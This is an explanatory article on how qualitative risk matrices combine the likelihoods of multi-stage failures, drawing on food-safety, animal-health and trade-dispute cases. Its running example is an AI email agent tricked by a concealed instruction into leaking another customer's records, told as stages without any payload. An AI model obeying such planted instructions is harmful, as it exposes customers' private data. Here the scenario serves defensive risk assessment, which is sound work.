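# Combining stage probabilities in qualitative risk matrices for multi-step failures

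## Why a multi-stage failure needs a rule for combining likelihoods

A risk matrix is a table for ranking possible harms. One axis gives a harm's likelihood, the other gives its severity, and the cell where the two ratings meet gives a risk level or priority. In a qualitative matrix, the ratings are words such as Low, Medium and High. Safety engineers, food regulators, animal-health agencies and information-security teams all use these tables. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend them to companies trying to build AI as capable as people across most cognitive tasks.

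The second axis, severity, is needed because frequency alone misleads. From 2012 the UK's Advisory Committee on the Microbiological Safety of Food (ACMSF) rated risks on a single six-word scale of likelihood. Campylobacter infection is more common than botulism, so readers could take it for the more important problem, even though botulism is much more dangerous. ACMSF's *Fixed-term group on multidimensional representation of risks* (2020) proposed a separate severity rating for this reason.

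A risk matrix takes likelihood as an input. In *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page for military projects, users look up a cell using the likelihood and severity they have already estimated for each possible accident. That works well enough when the accident is one event, but many failures involve several. A foreign plant pest does damage only if it arrives alive with a shipment, reaches a host plant, establishes itself and then spreads. Each event required for the harm is a stage, and a sequence of stages that results in a given harm if all of them occur is a pathway. The pest's assessor has four likelihoods, one for each stage, but can enter only one in the matrix.

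DAFF's *Detailed method for a plant import risk analysis* (2026), the current procedure of Australia's agriculture department, describes the whole process. Analysts rate the four stages in words, use a lookup table to combine the four ratings into one, and then find the risk in a second table, where the combined rating sets the row and the consequences set the column. Australia accepts a risk of Very Low and requires protective measures for anything above it. If a pest has High consequences and its combined likelihood is Extremely Low, the risk is Very Low and the trade needs no extra measures. If the combined likelihood is one step higher, the risk is Low, and the importer faces treatments, inspections or other restrictions. The rule for combining the stage ratings can therefore determine whether measures are required, even when nobody disputes the ratings.

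### The running example

Suppose that an AI agent answers a company's customer email. It reads each message, looks things up in the company's systems and writes a reply. An attacker sends a message with a concealed instruction, meant to make the agent disclose another customer's records. The harm requires four stages:

| Stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The malicious instruction reaches the agent | High |
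| 2. The agent follows the instruction | Medium |
| 3. The agent has the access needed | Medium |
| 4. A final check fails to stop the result | Low |

The example is invented but realistic. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assesses a personal AI agent that handles customer support email for a small booking business. There too, a malicious customer succeeds only if several things go right in the same attempt.

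The assessor can easily pick a severity column, because a leak of customer records is serious, but picking the likelihood row is harder. Entering each stage in the matrix separately does not help, because an instruction harms nobody if the agent ignores it. The High in the first line is the likelihood that an instruction arrives, but the severity column describes a leak.

Koessler and Schuett suggest something similar for catastrophic risks that are too hard to rate as a whole. A company could split "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" into the risks of users getting past each of its safeguards, and rate those. This may well help the company decide which safeguard to repair first. But the attack itself still has no likelihood rating, so the company can't compare its risk with that of other catastrophes.

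### Conditional ratings and the chain rule

What the single rating ought to express is the compound probability, which is the probability that every stage of the pathway occurs in one attempt. Probability theory has an exact formula for it, the chain rule of probability. For two stages, A and then B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

With more stages the pattern continues, and each new factor is the probability of the next stage given that all the earlier ones have occurred. For the email agent:

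P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

This is a theorem, and it holds whether or not the stages influence one another.

In the first stage, the instruction reaches the agent in 60 of 100 hypothetical attempts. In the second, the agent follows it in 18 of those 60. P(A) is then 0.6 and P(B given A) is 18/60, or 0.3. Their product is 0.18, which matches the count of 18 in 100.

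A conditional rating should reflect the 0.3, which is how likely the stage is given that all earlier stages have occurred. An unconditional rating reflects how likely the stage is across all cases, whatever happened earlier. The agent cannot follow an instruction that never arrived, so across all 100 attempts it follows one 18 times, and the unconditional probability is 0.18. An assessor who multiplies 0.6 by 0.18 gets 0.108, which counts the first stage twice and understates the compound probability by 40 percent. Both 0.3 and 0.18 are correct answers to "how likely is the agent to follow a malicious instruction?", so if a rating form lists only the names of the stages, each expert has to guess which answer the assessor wants.

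The four ratings in the running example are conditional. A rating of Low for the last stage means that the check seldom fails on a reply the agent has written under a malicious instruction. It does not cover how often the check fails on ordinary mail.

Every factor in the chain rule is at most 1, so the compound probability can never exceed the smallest of the conditional probabilities. This limit is a test for any rule that combines ratings, and some official options fail it. NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, the US standards agency's guide to information-security risk assessment, has organisations rate how likely a threat event is to begin, how likely it is to cause harm once begun (a conditional rating), and then the overall likelihood. For the overall rating, they may use the maximum of the first two, the minimum, either one alone, a weighted average, or a rule of their own. The maximum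 and the weighted average can both exceed the smaller of the two likelihoods. NIST ties the choice to an organisation's attitude to risk, and a cautious organisation may want a rating that errs upwards, but that rating is then a policy choice rather than an estimate of how likely the harm is. NIST does ask organisations to state their rule, which lets readers see how they reached the rating.

### Words, bands and a common scale

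The chain rule multiplies numerical probabilities, but the assessor has only ratings such as Low, Medium and High. These ratings form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. The order alone does not determine whether two Mediums combine to make a Medium, a Low or something lower still. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, counts ordinal scales and arithmetic on ratings among 24 problems with risk matrices, and would replace the matrices entirely with fully quantitative assessment.

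A milder remedy is to give each word a band, the range of probabilities it stands for on a given scale. *Semi-quantitative risk characterization*, a chapter of food-safety guidance from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), states that assessors can combine labels consistently only if each label has a numerical range, and even then it advises considerable caution. One reason is that studies have found that even professionals who regularly make decisions from risk assessments disagree about what "likely" or "almost certain" means. Another is that people choose likelihood words partly by how severe the outcome is. FAO notes that a 5 percent chance of diarrhoea from some food might be called "low", while a 10 percent chance of death from the same food might be called "high". In a matrix, this habit counts severity twice, once on its own axis and once in the likelihood word.

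Likelihood scales can use different bands. The table compares the common scale, which all the worked examples here use, with DAFF's scale and an example scale from FAO and WHO's *Microbiological Risk Assessment Guidance for Food* (2021), which the two UN agencies wrote for assessors of foodborne disease.

| Rating | Common scale | DAFF | FAO and WHO example (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | below 0.001 | up to 0.000001 | indistinguishable from 0 |
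| Extremely low | not used | 0.000001 to 0.001 | not used |
| Very low | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.05 | below 0.0001 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Medium (DAFF: Moderate) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| High | 0.5 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Very high | not used | not used | above 0.1 |

On the common scale, a value that falls exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher band. An event with a probability of 0.2 is Medium on the common scale, Low for DAFF and Very high for FAO and WHO. All three ratings are valid. People who study foodborne illness mostly deal with events that are rare for any one person in any one year, so they need most of their labels for low probabilities. But if a rating is copied from one scale to another without its band, the probability it represents can change a hundredfold or more. FAO and WHO are inconsistent even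 within their own guidance, where a hypothetical pathway a few pages before the example scale labels a stage with a probability of 0.1 as Low. DAFF's analysts do not calculate with their ranges and use them only to illustrate where one label ends and the next begins.

The steps also differ in size. The Ministry of Defence describes adjacent bands as typically a factor of ten apart. ACMSF says the boundaries between its verbal categories are "not uniquely defined", but offers indicative boundaries roughly a factor of thirty apart. On the common scale, Very low and Low each span a factor of ten, Medium a factor of five and High a factor of two, while Negligible has no lower limit. How far apart the probabilities of two stages with the same rating can be therefore depends on the rating. The 0.3 and the 0.18 of the two-stage count above are both Medium, so a reader could not tell from the rating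 alone that one assessor had answered the conditional question and another the unconditional one.

A likelihood band also needs a unit. ACMSF describes its top category as "Events occur almost certainly", yet the indicative boundary is 1,700 cases per 100,000 person-years, or fewer than two cases a year among a hundred people. The description fits a whole country, where some case is certain, but not an individual diner. Koessler and Schuett ask for a stated time horizon on the likelihood axis for a similar reason. On the common scale, the unit is one attempt, so a rating does not yet account for an attacker who tries again or has another pathway to the same harm.

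### Three rules and no agreed standard

FAO and WHO hold that a verbal assessment should obey the basic principles of probability, but acknowledge that there are "no clear rules" for combining verbal probabilities. Their hypothetical pathway has four stages with probabilities 0.1, 0.001, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.000045. An assessor who has only the verbal ratings for these stages (Low, Very low, Medium and High) can conclude no more than "Very low (or lower)". One proposal in the guidance is to stop there and give the decision-maker a summary of the findings and uncertainties for each stage. This loses no information, but it doesn't produce an overall likelihood to enter in a risk matrix.

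Assessors who need the entry mostly reach for one of three rules.

- Under the minimum rule, the pathway gets the rating of its least likely stage.
- Under the multiplicative rule, the assessor turns the ratings into numbers or ranges, multiplies them, and turns the product back into a rating.
- With a two-way table, the assessor looks up one combined rating for a pair of ratings in a grid (published grids differ) and, if there are more stages, applies the grid again to the result so far and the next stage, a procedure called the chained rule and not to be confused with the chain rule of probability.

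The choice of combining method is best documented in animal health, because trade rules oblige governments to justify import restrictions with a risk assessment and data are often thin. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* (Horigan, Simons and colleagues, 2023) covers 56 articles, 41 of them case studies and 15 reviews, selected from a search of two scientific literature databases in September 2022. It found no universally recognised standard for combining the probabilities of the steps in a pathway. The articles used different methods and did not always make clear which. Some assessors rejected combining tables, arguing that they make subjective ratings look scientifically rigorous and lose information with each multiplication, and instead used written reasoning to reach an overall level.

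Likelihood scales differ even before any stages are combined. The articles used between four and seven likelihood levels, and among the definitions that Horigan and colleagues collected, "moderate" means a less than 50:50 chance in one scheme and "likely to occur with a high probability" in another. Two teams could therefore apply the same rule to the same words and mean different things by the result.

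The review covers only peer-reviewed work and leaves out food-safety assessments made for public health. Its authors guess that 70 to 80 percent of the qualitative assessments governments commission are never published, but they could not check that figure. Agencies may follow more uniform in-house rules than the published assessments suggest. DAFF does, but one agency's rules are not a standard for the field.

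Horigan and colleagues also confuse conditional probability with independence, and the distinction matters for all three rules. They describe most of the pathways as series of conditional probabilities, in which each step must occur before the next is possible, and then infer that the likelihood of each step is independent of the step before. This does not follow, because a conditional rating takes the earlier stages as given, whereas independence means that their occurrence does not change the likelihood of the next stage. An instruction deceptive enough to persuade the email agent may also be deceptive enough to get past the final check. The chain rule then requires the check's failure rate on such instructions, even if the check rarely fails on anything else.

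## The minimum rule: rating a pathway by its least likely stage

The minimum rule needs no multiplication, because the pathway takes its lowest stage rating. The email agent's stages are rated High, Medium, Medium and Low, so its pathway is rated Low. The final check, which is the stage rated Low, determines this result, and the pathway would still be rated Low if the other three stages were all High or all Low.

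Horigan and colleagues list the minimum rule among the most common ways of combining ratings in animal health, and cite six papers that use it. Written as a two-way table, the rule puts the lower of the two ratings in each cell. An assessor with more than two stages can combine them in any order and get the same answer, which is not true of every such table.

The review traces the table to *A qualitative risk assessment methodology for scientific expert panels* (Dufour, Plee and colleagues, 2011), which describes how the animal-health panel of France's food-safety agency rates risks when data are scarce and time is short. Horigan and colleagues state the underlying principle in two ways. The first is that the product of two probabilities is never greater than the lower one, which is always true. The second is that the product always equals the lower one, which is true only if the other probability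 is 1 or the lower one is 0.

An earlier table from the French agency follows the first version. Miller, Etter and colleagues (2009), including Dufour, used it in *Analyse qualitative du risque d'introduction de la peste des petits ruminants* to assess whether a viral disease of sheep and goats could reach France. On the table's ten-level scale, no combined rating is above the lower of the two ratings being combined, but many are below it. For instance, two Lows combine to give Extremely low, two levels down. Under the minimum rule, two Lows stay Low, the highest rating the principle allows.

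### An upper limit used as an estimate

By the chain rule, the compound probability cannot exceed the smallest conditional probability. The same limit holds for unconditional probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the proof takes two lines:

Every attempt in which all n stages occur is an attempt in which stage k occurs, so P(all) ≤ p_k.

This is true of every stage, including the least likely, so P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

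There is a lower limit too. Stage k fails to occur with probability 1 − p_k, and the probability that at least one stage fails to occur cannot exceed the sum of these. P(all) is therefore at least 1 minus that sum, which simplifies to p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1). This can be negative, in which case the limit is 0. Together the two limits are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

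The bounds hold however the stages influence one another. With five stages at 0.9 each, the compound probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, and if the stages are independent it is 0.59. With five stages at 0.3 each, it is between 0 and 0.3. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that the bounds are sharp for any number of events without logical links between them, so narrowing the range requires more information than the stage probabilities.

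The minimum rule takes the top of this range. With unconditional ratings, this is exactly right only when the least likely stage never occurs without all the others. In the earlier two-stage count, for example, the smaller unconditional probability, 0.18, is also the compound probability, while the smaller conditional probability, 0.3, is too high. With conditional ratings, the compound probability is the product, which equals the minimum only if every other stage is certain or one stage is impossible. The rule can therefore be most accurate with unconditional ratings, even though multiplying those ratings can give the wrong result.

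Analysts who do not know how their inputs depend on one another can also report both ends of a range. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) does this with related bounds for numerical models. In a worked example, simplifying or ignoring dependence made the range of plausible outcomes look narrower. The minimum rule gives only an upper limit, so a result of "Low" would be more accurately written as "Low or lower". FAO and WHO write their minimum-rule result for a four-stage food pathway this way, as "Very low (or lower)". But a risk matrix has no row for "or lower", so an assessor who enters the result there treats the upper limit as an estimate.

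### How the overstatement grows

Suppose that a pathway has n independent stages, each with probability p. Its compound probability is pⁿ, while the minimum is p. The rule is therefore too high by a factor of p / pⁿ, or p to the power −(n − 1). If p is the conditional probability of each stage, the same factor applies without any assumption of independence. For stages at 0.3, which are Medium on the common scale, the minimum rule gives Medium however many there are:

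| Stages at 0.3 | Compound probability | Correct rating | Minimum too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Medium | 1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | Low | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.027 | Low | 11 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | Very low | 37 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | Very low | 123 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | Negligible | 412 |

The size of the error depends heavily on the stage probability p. With five stages at 0.9, the minimum overstates the pathway's probability by a factor of only 1.5, and both values are High. With two stages at 0.05, the factor is 20. The rule works well when one stage is doubtful and the rest are nearly certain, but badly when several are doubtful.

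The minimum rule overstates the likelihood of some pathways more than others, so it can rank them in the wrong order. This matters even to a cautious assessor who may not mind ratings that are too high, because people use risk matrices to rank harms. For example, the rule rates the pathway of five stages at 0.3 Medium, and a pathway of three stages at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.09 Low. Their compound probabilities are 0.0024 and 0.073, so the pathway rated Low is 30 times as likely, and a team that worked down the list would start with the less likely pathway.

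The rating also depends on how finely the assessor divides the pathway, so a more detailed analysis can make the same system look more dangerous. Suppose the email agent's final check consists of an automatic filter, which misses 30 percent of bad replies, and a human reviewer, who misses 30 percent of the bad replies that the filter lets through. The check as a whole fails with probability 0.09, so it is Low if rated as a single stage. If the assessor splits it into two stages, each is Medium, and the pathway's rating rises to Medium because no other stage is Low.

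### Safeguards that earn no credit

Under the minimum rule, adding a stage changes a pathway's rating only if the new stage is rated lower than all the others. A safeguard adds a stage because the harm now also requires the safeguard to fail. If the company gives its email agent a second final check, and that check fails on one in twenty of the replies that get past the first, the leak becomes 20 times less likely. The pathway still stays Low, because the new stage is Low and the lowest rating was already Low. Adding ten such checks, or restricting the agent's access so that the third stage drops from Medium to Low, would also leave the pathway at Low.

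*A Qualitative Risk Assessment of Rabies Reintroduction Into the Rabies Low-Risk Zone* (Rinchen, Tenzin and colleagues, 2020) estimated how likely rabies was to return to the parts of Bhutan that had reported no cases since 1991. It combined ratings with a six-level version of the minimum table, credited to Dufour and colleagues, and drew on 13 local experts where data were missing. For rabies to enter with a pet dog, the dog must be infected (Low) and travel into the zone (Low), so the combined rating is Low.

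They then repeated the assessment with Bhutan's existing controls in place. For entry to occur, the owner now also has to be unaware of the compulsory check-up before travel (Low), and the highway checkpoint has to miss the dog (Medium). The overall rating was still Low. The Bhutan scale is verbal, but if its words had the same probability bands as the common scale and the ratings were conditional, the two extra stages would make entry at least 20 times less likely. The compound probability would be below 0.0005, which is Negligible on the common scale.

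The controls did lower the rating for stray dogs. Without them, every stage of entry was rated Medium. With them, the experts rated both the chance that surveillance would miss rabid dogs and the chance that the public would fail to report them as Very low, so entry dropped to Very low. Either control alone would have had the same effect. In the final results, pet dogs were the riskiest of the three routes studied, ahead of strays and cattle. That order may be right, but each route's likelihood depends only on its lowest rating, and the checks on pet dogs did not change the likelihood for that route.

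### The Kavango Zambezi fences

Veterinary fences in southern Africa's Kavango Zambezi conservation area were built to protect cattle from disease carried by buffalo and other cattle herds, but they also block the movements of elephants. In *Using qualitative risk assessment to re-evaluate the veterinary fence paradigm*, Rosen, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing sections of three fences would spread livestock disease. They used a modified version of the Bhutan table, and the combinations they describe follow the minimum rule. They call the stages with the lowest ratings "risk bottlenecks" and write that "the overall pathway risk defaults to this level".

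The assessment covered 20 combinations of fence, disease, route and country. Removing the fences did not change the likelihood rating for any of them. For example, the likelihood of foot and mouth disease passing from buffalo to Botswana's cattle across the Northern Buffalo fence was Very low with or without the fence, because the two species seldom have the kind of contact that transmits the virus.

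The unchanged ratings are weaker evidence than they look. If removing a fence raised another stage of that pathway from Low to High, transmission would become at least five times as likely on the common scale, and possibly nearly a hundred times, yet the minimum rule would still give Very low. Although the rule cannot understate the likelihood of a pathway, it can understate the difference between two versions of it, which is what the study was designed to measure. Rosen and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that each rating is a range, so two scenarios with the same rating may not have exactly the same risk.

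Their case for removal does not depend on the ratings alone, because much of the fencing was already broken and the sections they chose had few cattle nearby. Officials from Botswana and Namibia also reviewed the results. The ratings had not changed for the Western Border fence either, but the officials declined to open it because they believed more livestock crossed it than the records showed.

The same study also probably overstates some likelihoods. Contagious bovine pleuropneumonia, a lung disease of cattle, can cross the Zambezi Border fence only if cattle on the Namibian side have it and cattle make the crossing. The study rates each of these stages Very low, and it rates the whole pathway Very low too. On the common scale, two conditional probabilities rated Very low multiply to less than 0.0001, which is Negligible.

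Looking for bottlenecks helped show which measures would change a pathway's rating. Moving the cattle out of a national park on the Namibian side would make a crossing there nearly impossible, which lowered the rating of several pathways to Negligible. Across the study, the proposed measures lowered the likelihood rating in six of the 20 cases.

### The case for the rule

The main advantage of the minimum rule is that it needs only an order, which is useful because verbal scales seldom come with agreed numbers. Assessors do not have to agree on what probability Medium stands for, as long as they agree that it is between Low and High and apply the same order to every stage. If they multiply scores instead, the ranking of pathways can depend on the numbers they choose. If Low, Medium and High score 1, 2 and 3, a pathway with two Mediums scores 4 and a pathway with a Low and a High scores 3.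 If High scores 5, the second pathway scores 5 and overtakes the first. The minimum rule rates the first pathway Medium and the second Low under either set of scores.

The rule's other advantage is that, if the ratings are correct, it cannot understate the probability that one attempt at one pathway completes every stage, however the stages depend on each other. This holds whether the ratings are conditional, unconditional or a mixture, because the compound probability is no greater than any of them. An assessor can therefore still rely on the result as an upper limit if the experts interpreted the question differently.

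Some other rules keep to this limit only some of the time. Gonzales, Roberts and colleagues (2018) had about a month to draft *Assessment of low pathogenic avian influenza virus transmission via raw poultry meat* for the EU's food-safety authority, and they combined their ratings with a short list of rules of thumb. Two equal ratings stay the same, and two ratings one grade apart take the lower, just as under the minimum rule. Ratings further apart give a rating between the two, unless one is Negligible. For example, a stage with a probability of at most 1 percent combined with one above 10 percent gives "Unlikely", which means more than 2 percent on their scale. But a pathway that includes the first stage can have a probability of at most 1 percent.

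The guarantee depends on correct ratings. Suppose the assessor of the email agent rates the final check by its record on ordinary mail, where it fails 5 percent of the time, but the check fails on 60 percent of replies written under a malicious instruction. If the first three stages have conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, the leak has a compound probability of 0.11, which is Medium. The minimum rule gives Low because the assessor used the failure rate for ordinary mail.

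Ordinary rating errors can also make the rule understate a pathway's probability, because rating a single stage too low can lower the rating of the whole pathway. Suppose a pathway has five independent stages, each with a probability of 0.95, so that its compound probability is 0.77 and its correct rating is High. If the assessor has a one-in-ten chance of rating each stage a step too low, and the errors are independent, at least one stage, and therefore the pathway, will be rated Medium 41 percent of the time. The risk of understatement is greatest when every stage is close to certain. It is lower for pathways with several doubtful stages, because the rule overstates their probability to begin with.

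## The multiplicative rule: turning words into numbers and multiplying

The multiplicative rule applies the chain rule of probability by replacing each stage's verbal rating with a number from its band and multiplying the numbers. Every stage with a probability below 1 lowers the product, so a safeguard reduces the combined probability even if another stage is already less likely. However, the assessor has to choose the numbers, and different choices for the same words can move the result by more than one band.

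The ratings should be conditional, because multiplying unconditional ones can go badly wrong if one stage makes the next more likely.

### Multiplying out the email agent

The email agent's stages are High, Medium, Medium and Low. One reasonable number for each band is its geometric midpoint, the square root of the lower end times the upper end. For Low, which runs from 0.01 to 0.1, this is √(0.01 × 0.1), or about 0.032. High becomes 0.71 and Medium 0.22, so:

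0.71 × 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.032 ≈ 0.0011

This is Very low, one step below the minimum rule's Low. If the company adds a second final check that is also Low, the product drops to 0.000035, which is Negligible. If it instead restricts the agent's access, lowering the third stage from Medium to Low, the product is 0.00016, also Negligible. Neither change would affect the rating under the minimum rule.

The multiplicative rule also correctly ranks the two pathways that the minimum rule put in the wrong order. Five stages at 0.3 are all rated Medium, and the numbers assigned to those ratings multiply to 0.0006. Stages at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.09 are rated High, High and Low, which gives a higher product of 0.016. The first product is still too low by a factor of four, since the correct value is 0.0024, but the minimum rule's estimate was off by a factor of 123.

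However, 0.0011 is only just above the boundary between Very low and Negligible. If the assessor used 0.028 instead of 0.032 for the final check, the leak's rating would drop to Negligible, and the check's Low rating gives no basis for choosing between the two numbers. Reporting the product alongside the word at least shows the reader how close the boundary is.

### Why the range widens

The four words only loosely determine the compound probability. Multiplying the lower ends of their bands gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00005, and multiplying the upper ends gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, so the result could be anywhere from Negligible to Low.

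The top of this range is 500 times the bottom. High spans a factor of 2, each Medium a factor of 5 and Low a factor of 10, and 2 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 500. In general, if the band for stage i runs from aᵢ to bᵢ:

(b₁ × … × bₙ) / (a₁ × … × aₙ) = (b₁/a₁) × … × (bₙ/aₙ)

If each band spans a factor of 10, the compound probability of n stages spans a factor of 10ⁿ. For four stages rated Low, it could be anywhere from 0.00000001 to 0.0001.

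The product reaches either extreme only if every stage's probability is at the same end of its band. If each probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, independently of the others, the middle 95 percent of products for the four Lows span a factor of about 170 instead of 10,000. That range may be too narrow, since the same people often rate all the stages, and a team that is too hopeful about one safeguard is probably too hopeful about the next.

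Under the same assumptions, the email agent's compound probability is Very low a little over half of the time and Negligible most of the rest, so a rating of "Very low" alone would be wrong almost half of the time.

### Which number to take from each band

The choice of number matters more as the bands get wider and the stages more numerous. For the email agent, the options give:

| Number used | High | Medium | Low | Product for the pathway | Rating |
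|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | Negligible |
| Geometric midpoint | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.032 | 0.0011 | Very low |
| Arithmetic midpoint | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.055 | 0.0037 | Very low |
| Upper end | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Low |

If the conditional ratings are correct, the compound probability cannot exceed the product of the upper ends of their ranges. For the email agent that limit is 0.025, a quarter of the 0.1 limit from the minimum rule, although both are rated Low. The limit can be far too high when many stages are rated High, because High counts as 1 and never lowers the product. Ten stages at 0.6 each have a compound probability of about 0.006, but their upper ends multiply to 1.

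Arithmetic midpoints, halfway between the two ends of a band, always give a larger product than geometric midpoints. If a band's upper end is r times its lower end, its arithmetic midpoint is (1 + r) / (2√r) times its geometric midpoint. This ratio is 1.06 for High and 1.74 for Low, so the arithmetic product for four Low stages is about nine times the geometric product.

Which of them is closer depends on where in the band the true probabilities fall. If every value between 0.01 and 0.1 is equally likely, multiplying arithmetic midpoints gives the exact average compound probability, provided the stages' values vary independently. But this also makes a stage rated Low nine times as likely to be between 0.05 and 0.095 as between 0.01 and 0.015, which is an odd assumption for someone who knows only the order of magnitude. If the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, arithmetic midpoints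 are too high.

Multiplying geometric midpoints then gives a product that is too high half of the time and too low the other half. The product understates the average true probability, because the underestimates are larger on average than the overestimates. For four stages rated Low, the average true probability is 2.3 times the product. A company that uses these products to add up expected leaks over many such pathways would therefore plan for too few leaks.

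Both kinds of midpoint underestimate the compound probability when stages are nearly certain. Ten stages at 0.99 have a compound probability of 0.90. But each stage is rated High, and ten geometric midpoints multiply to 0.03, which is Low. Arithmetic midpoints also give Low. An assessor could therefore make a system look safer by listing trivial steps, such as the mail server being switched on. A separate band for near-certain stages would fix most of this error.

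The Negligible category causes a different problem. It has no lower limit above 0, so its geometric midpoint is 0, which would make the entire pathway impossible. The assessor has to invent a number instead, and that number can largely determine the answer if one stage is Negligible.

### Multiplying ranks

Some methods multiply numbers that are not probabilities. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method, a team ranks each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ranks into a "risk priority number". Krisper objects that multiplication has no meaning on an ordinal scale, where the numbers are only placeholders for class labels. This problem is easier to miss when "high" and "moderate" are written as 3 and 2.

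Suppose the assessor scores the common scale from 1 for Negligible to 5 for High. The email agent's pathway then scores 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240. Adding a second final check, also rated Low, triples the score to 720, even though it makes the leak less likely. This happens because every score is at least 1, so an extra stage can never lower the product, whereas multiplying by another probability can never raise it.

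Dividing each score by 5 keeps the product below 1 but doesn't make it a probability. The original pathway would get 240/625, or 0.38, which is more than 300 times the 0.0011 from the geometric midpoints. The scores are spaced incorrectly, because going from Low to Medium multiplies the score by 1.33 but the probability by about 7.

Adding ranks can work if they stand for powers of ten. If rank k means a probability of 10 to the power −k, then stages ranked 1, 2 and 1 add up to 4, which matches the product 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001. This is one attraction of order-of-magnitude bands for rating AI failures. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, similarly adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, on scales that Krisper describes as logarithmic. The boundaries between ranks still matter there, because moving a borderline rating down one step can lower the required safety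 level from D to C, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

A verbal rating that sounds like a likelihood may not be one. *Eliciting and combining decision criteria using a limited palette of utility functions*, by Holt, Leach and colleagues, describes a European plant-health scheme with about 50 questions, each answered on a five-point scale. Assessors often expected two "medium" answers to combine into "medium", but multiplying the underlying probabilities would give a lower rating. The designers therefore rejected multiplication and offered a choice of tables that take the lower rating, the higher one, or something in between.

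They were probably right for much of that scheme. Some of the questions concern quantities such as the volume of a shipment, and Holt and colleagues note that the ratings are essentially relative and usually have no numerical interpretation. But when the two answers are probabilities of events that must both occur, the assessors' expectation is wrong. On the common scale, two Mediums multiply to between 0.01 and 0.25, and multiplying their geometric midpoints gives 0.05, which is Low. Assessors approved of the tables in workshops, which shows that the tables match how assessors think but is weaker evidence that the results are accurate.

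### Tools that do the multiplication

Several animal- and plant-health tools automatically convert words to numbers and back. Horigan and colleagues call these tools semi-quantitative and describe three in some detail.

NORA is the simplest. It multiplies the probabilities of steps in series, sums those of parallel routes, and converts the result into a "verbal score". Summing is exact if only one route can occur at a time, and approximately correct if all the probabilities are small. The developers added the verbal score because some users want numbers but others are only comfortable with words. They also warn users to check whether a result falls near the boundary of its class, where a small change in the inputs can change the word.

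MINTRISK and the Australian biosecurity method use simulation. They draw a random value for each step, combine the values, and repeat this many times, producing a spread of possible results instead of a single product. In MINTRISK, assessors also state how uncertain they are about each input. MINTRISK draws values from triangular distributions on a linear scale between 0 and 1, then translates the results into a score for each step and one for the whole pathway.

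The Australian method uses uniform distributions, in which every value between the minimum and maximum is equally likely. If the draws are independent, the average simulated product equals the product of the arithmetic midpoints. A triangular distribution also has a most likely value between the minimum and maximum, so its average can be above or below the midpoint. For a Low stage whose most likely value is 0.03, the average draw is 0.047, compared with 0.055 for a uniform distribution.

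Unlike a single product, simulation shows how the range widens as probabilities are multiplied. But it can't correct poorly chosen input ranges, which were part of the reason a government lost a trade dispute.

### New Zealand's apples

Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921, after fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, reached Auckland. In 2006 Biosecurity Australia, the agency then responsible for import risk, published an assessment that allowed imports only under strict conditions. New Zealand challenged the conditions at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require such measures to be based on a proper risk assessment.

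According to the WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Apples* (2010), the assessment used six likelihood words, each with a probability interval. DAFF's scale has the same intervals today. The analysts assigned values or ranges to each step, using uniform distributions where they had too little information to pick a most likely value, and combined them in a simulation program. They estimated that 3.9 percent of imported apples would carry the fire blight bacterium. To cause an outbreak, the bacterium would then have to pass from a discarded apple to a susceptible plant, establish itself and spread.

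For the transfer to a plant, the analysts used the interval for "negligible", which the table defined as an event that "would almost certainly not occur". The interval ran from 0 to one in a million per apple, so with a uniform distribution the average was one in two million.

Although that number is small, the analysts expected about 150 million apples a year. The overall annual probability came out as Very low and the consequences as High, which made the risk Low, one step above the level Australia accepts. Australia therefore required measures such as disinfection and symptom-free orchards.

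A WTO panel ruled against Australia in August 2010. Among other things, it criticized the interval for negligible events because, combined with a uniform distribution, it made those events too likely. Ricardo Sgrillo, one of the panel's experts, pointed out that a uniform draw between 0 and one in a million exceeds one in ten million 90 percent of the time. The panel said the simulation would therefore "over represent the numbers in the higher end of the chosen range", a passage New Zealand (2010) quoted in its submission on appeal.

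New Zealand's submission also used Australia's own figures for another step, in which clean apples pick up the bacterium during packing and transport. Australia's analysts had given this step the negligible interval, meant for events that "would almost certainly not occur", yet they expected it to happen to 72 apples a year, which is more than one a week.

The interval mattered more than the shape of the distribution. Sgrillo suggested a triangular distribution, but even one that peaks at zero has an average of 0.33 in a million, only a third below the uniform distribution's 0.5 in a million. Lowering the top of the interval from one in a million to one in 100 million reduces the average a hundredfold. New Zealand calculated that, with everything else unchanged, the model would then predict an outbreak every 2,220 years instead of every 22. The likelihood would drop to Extremely low, and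 the apples would need no further measures.

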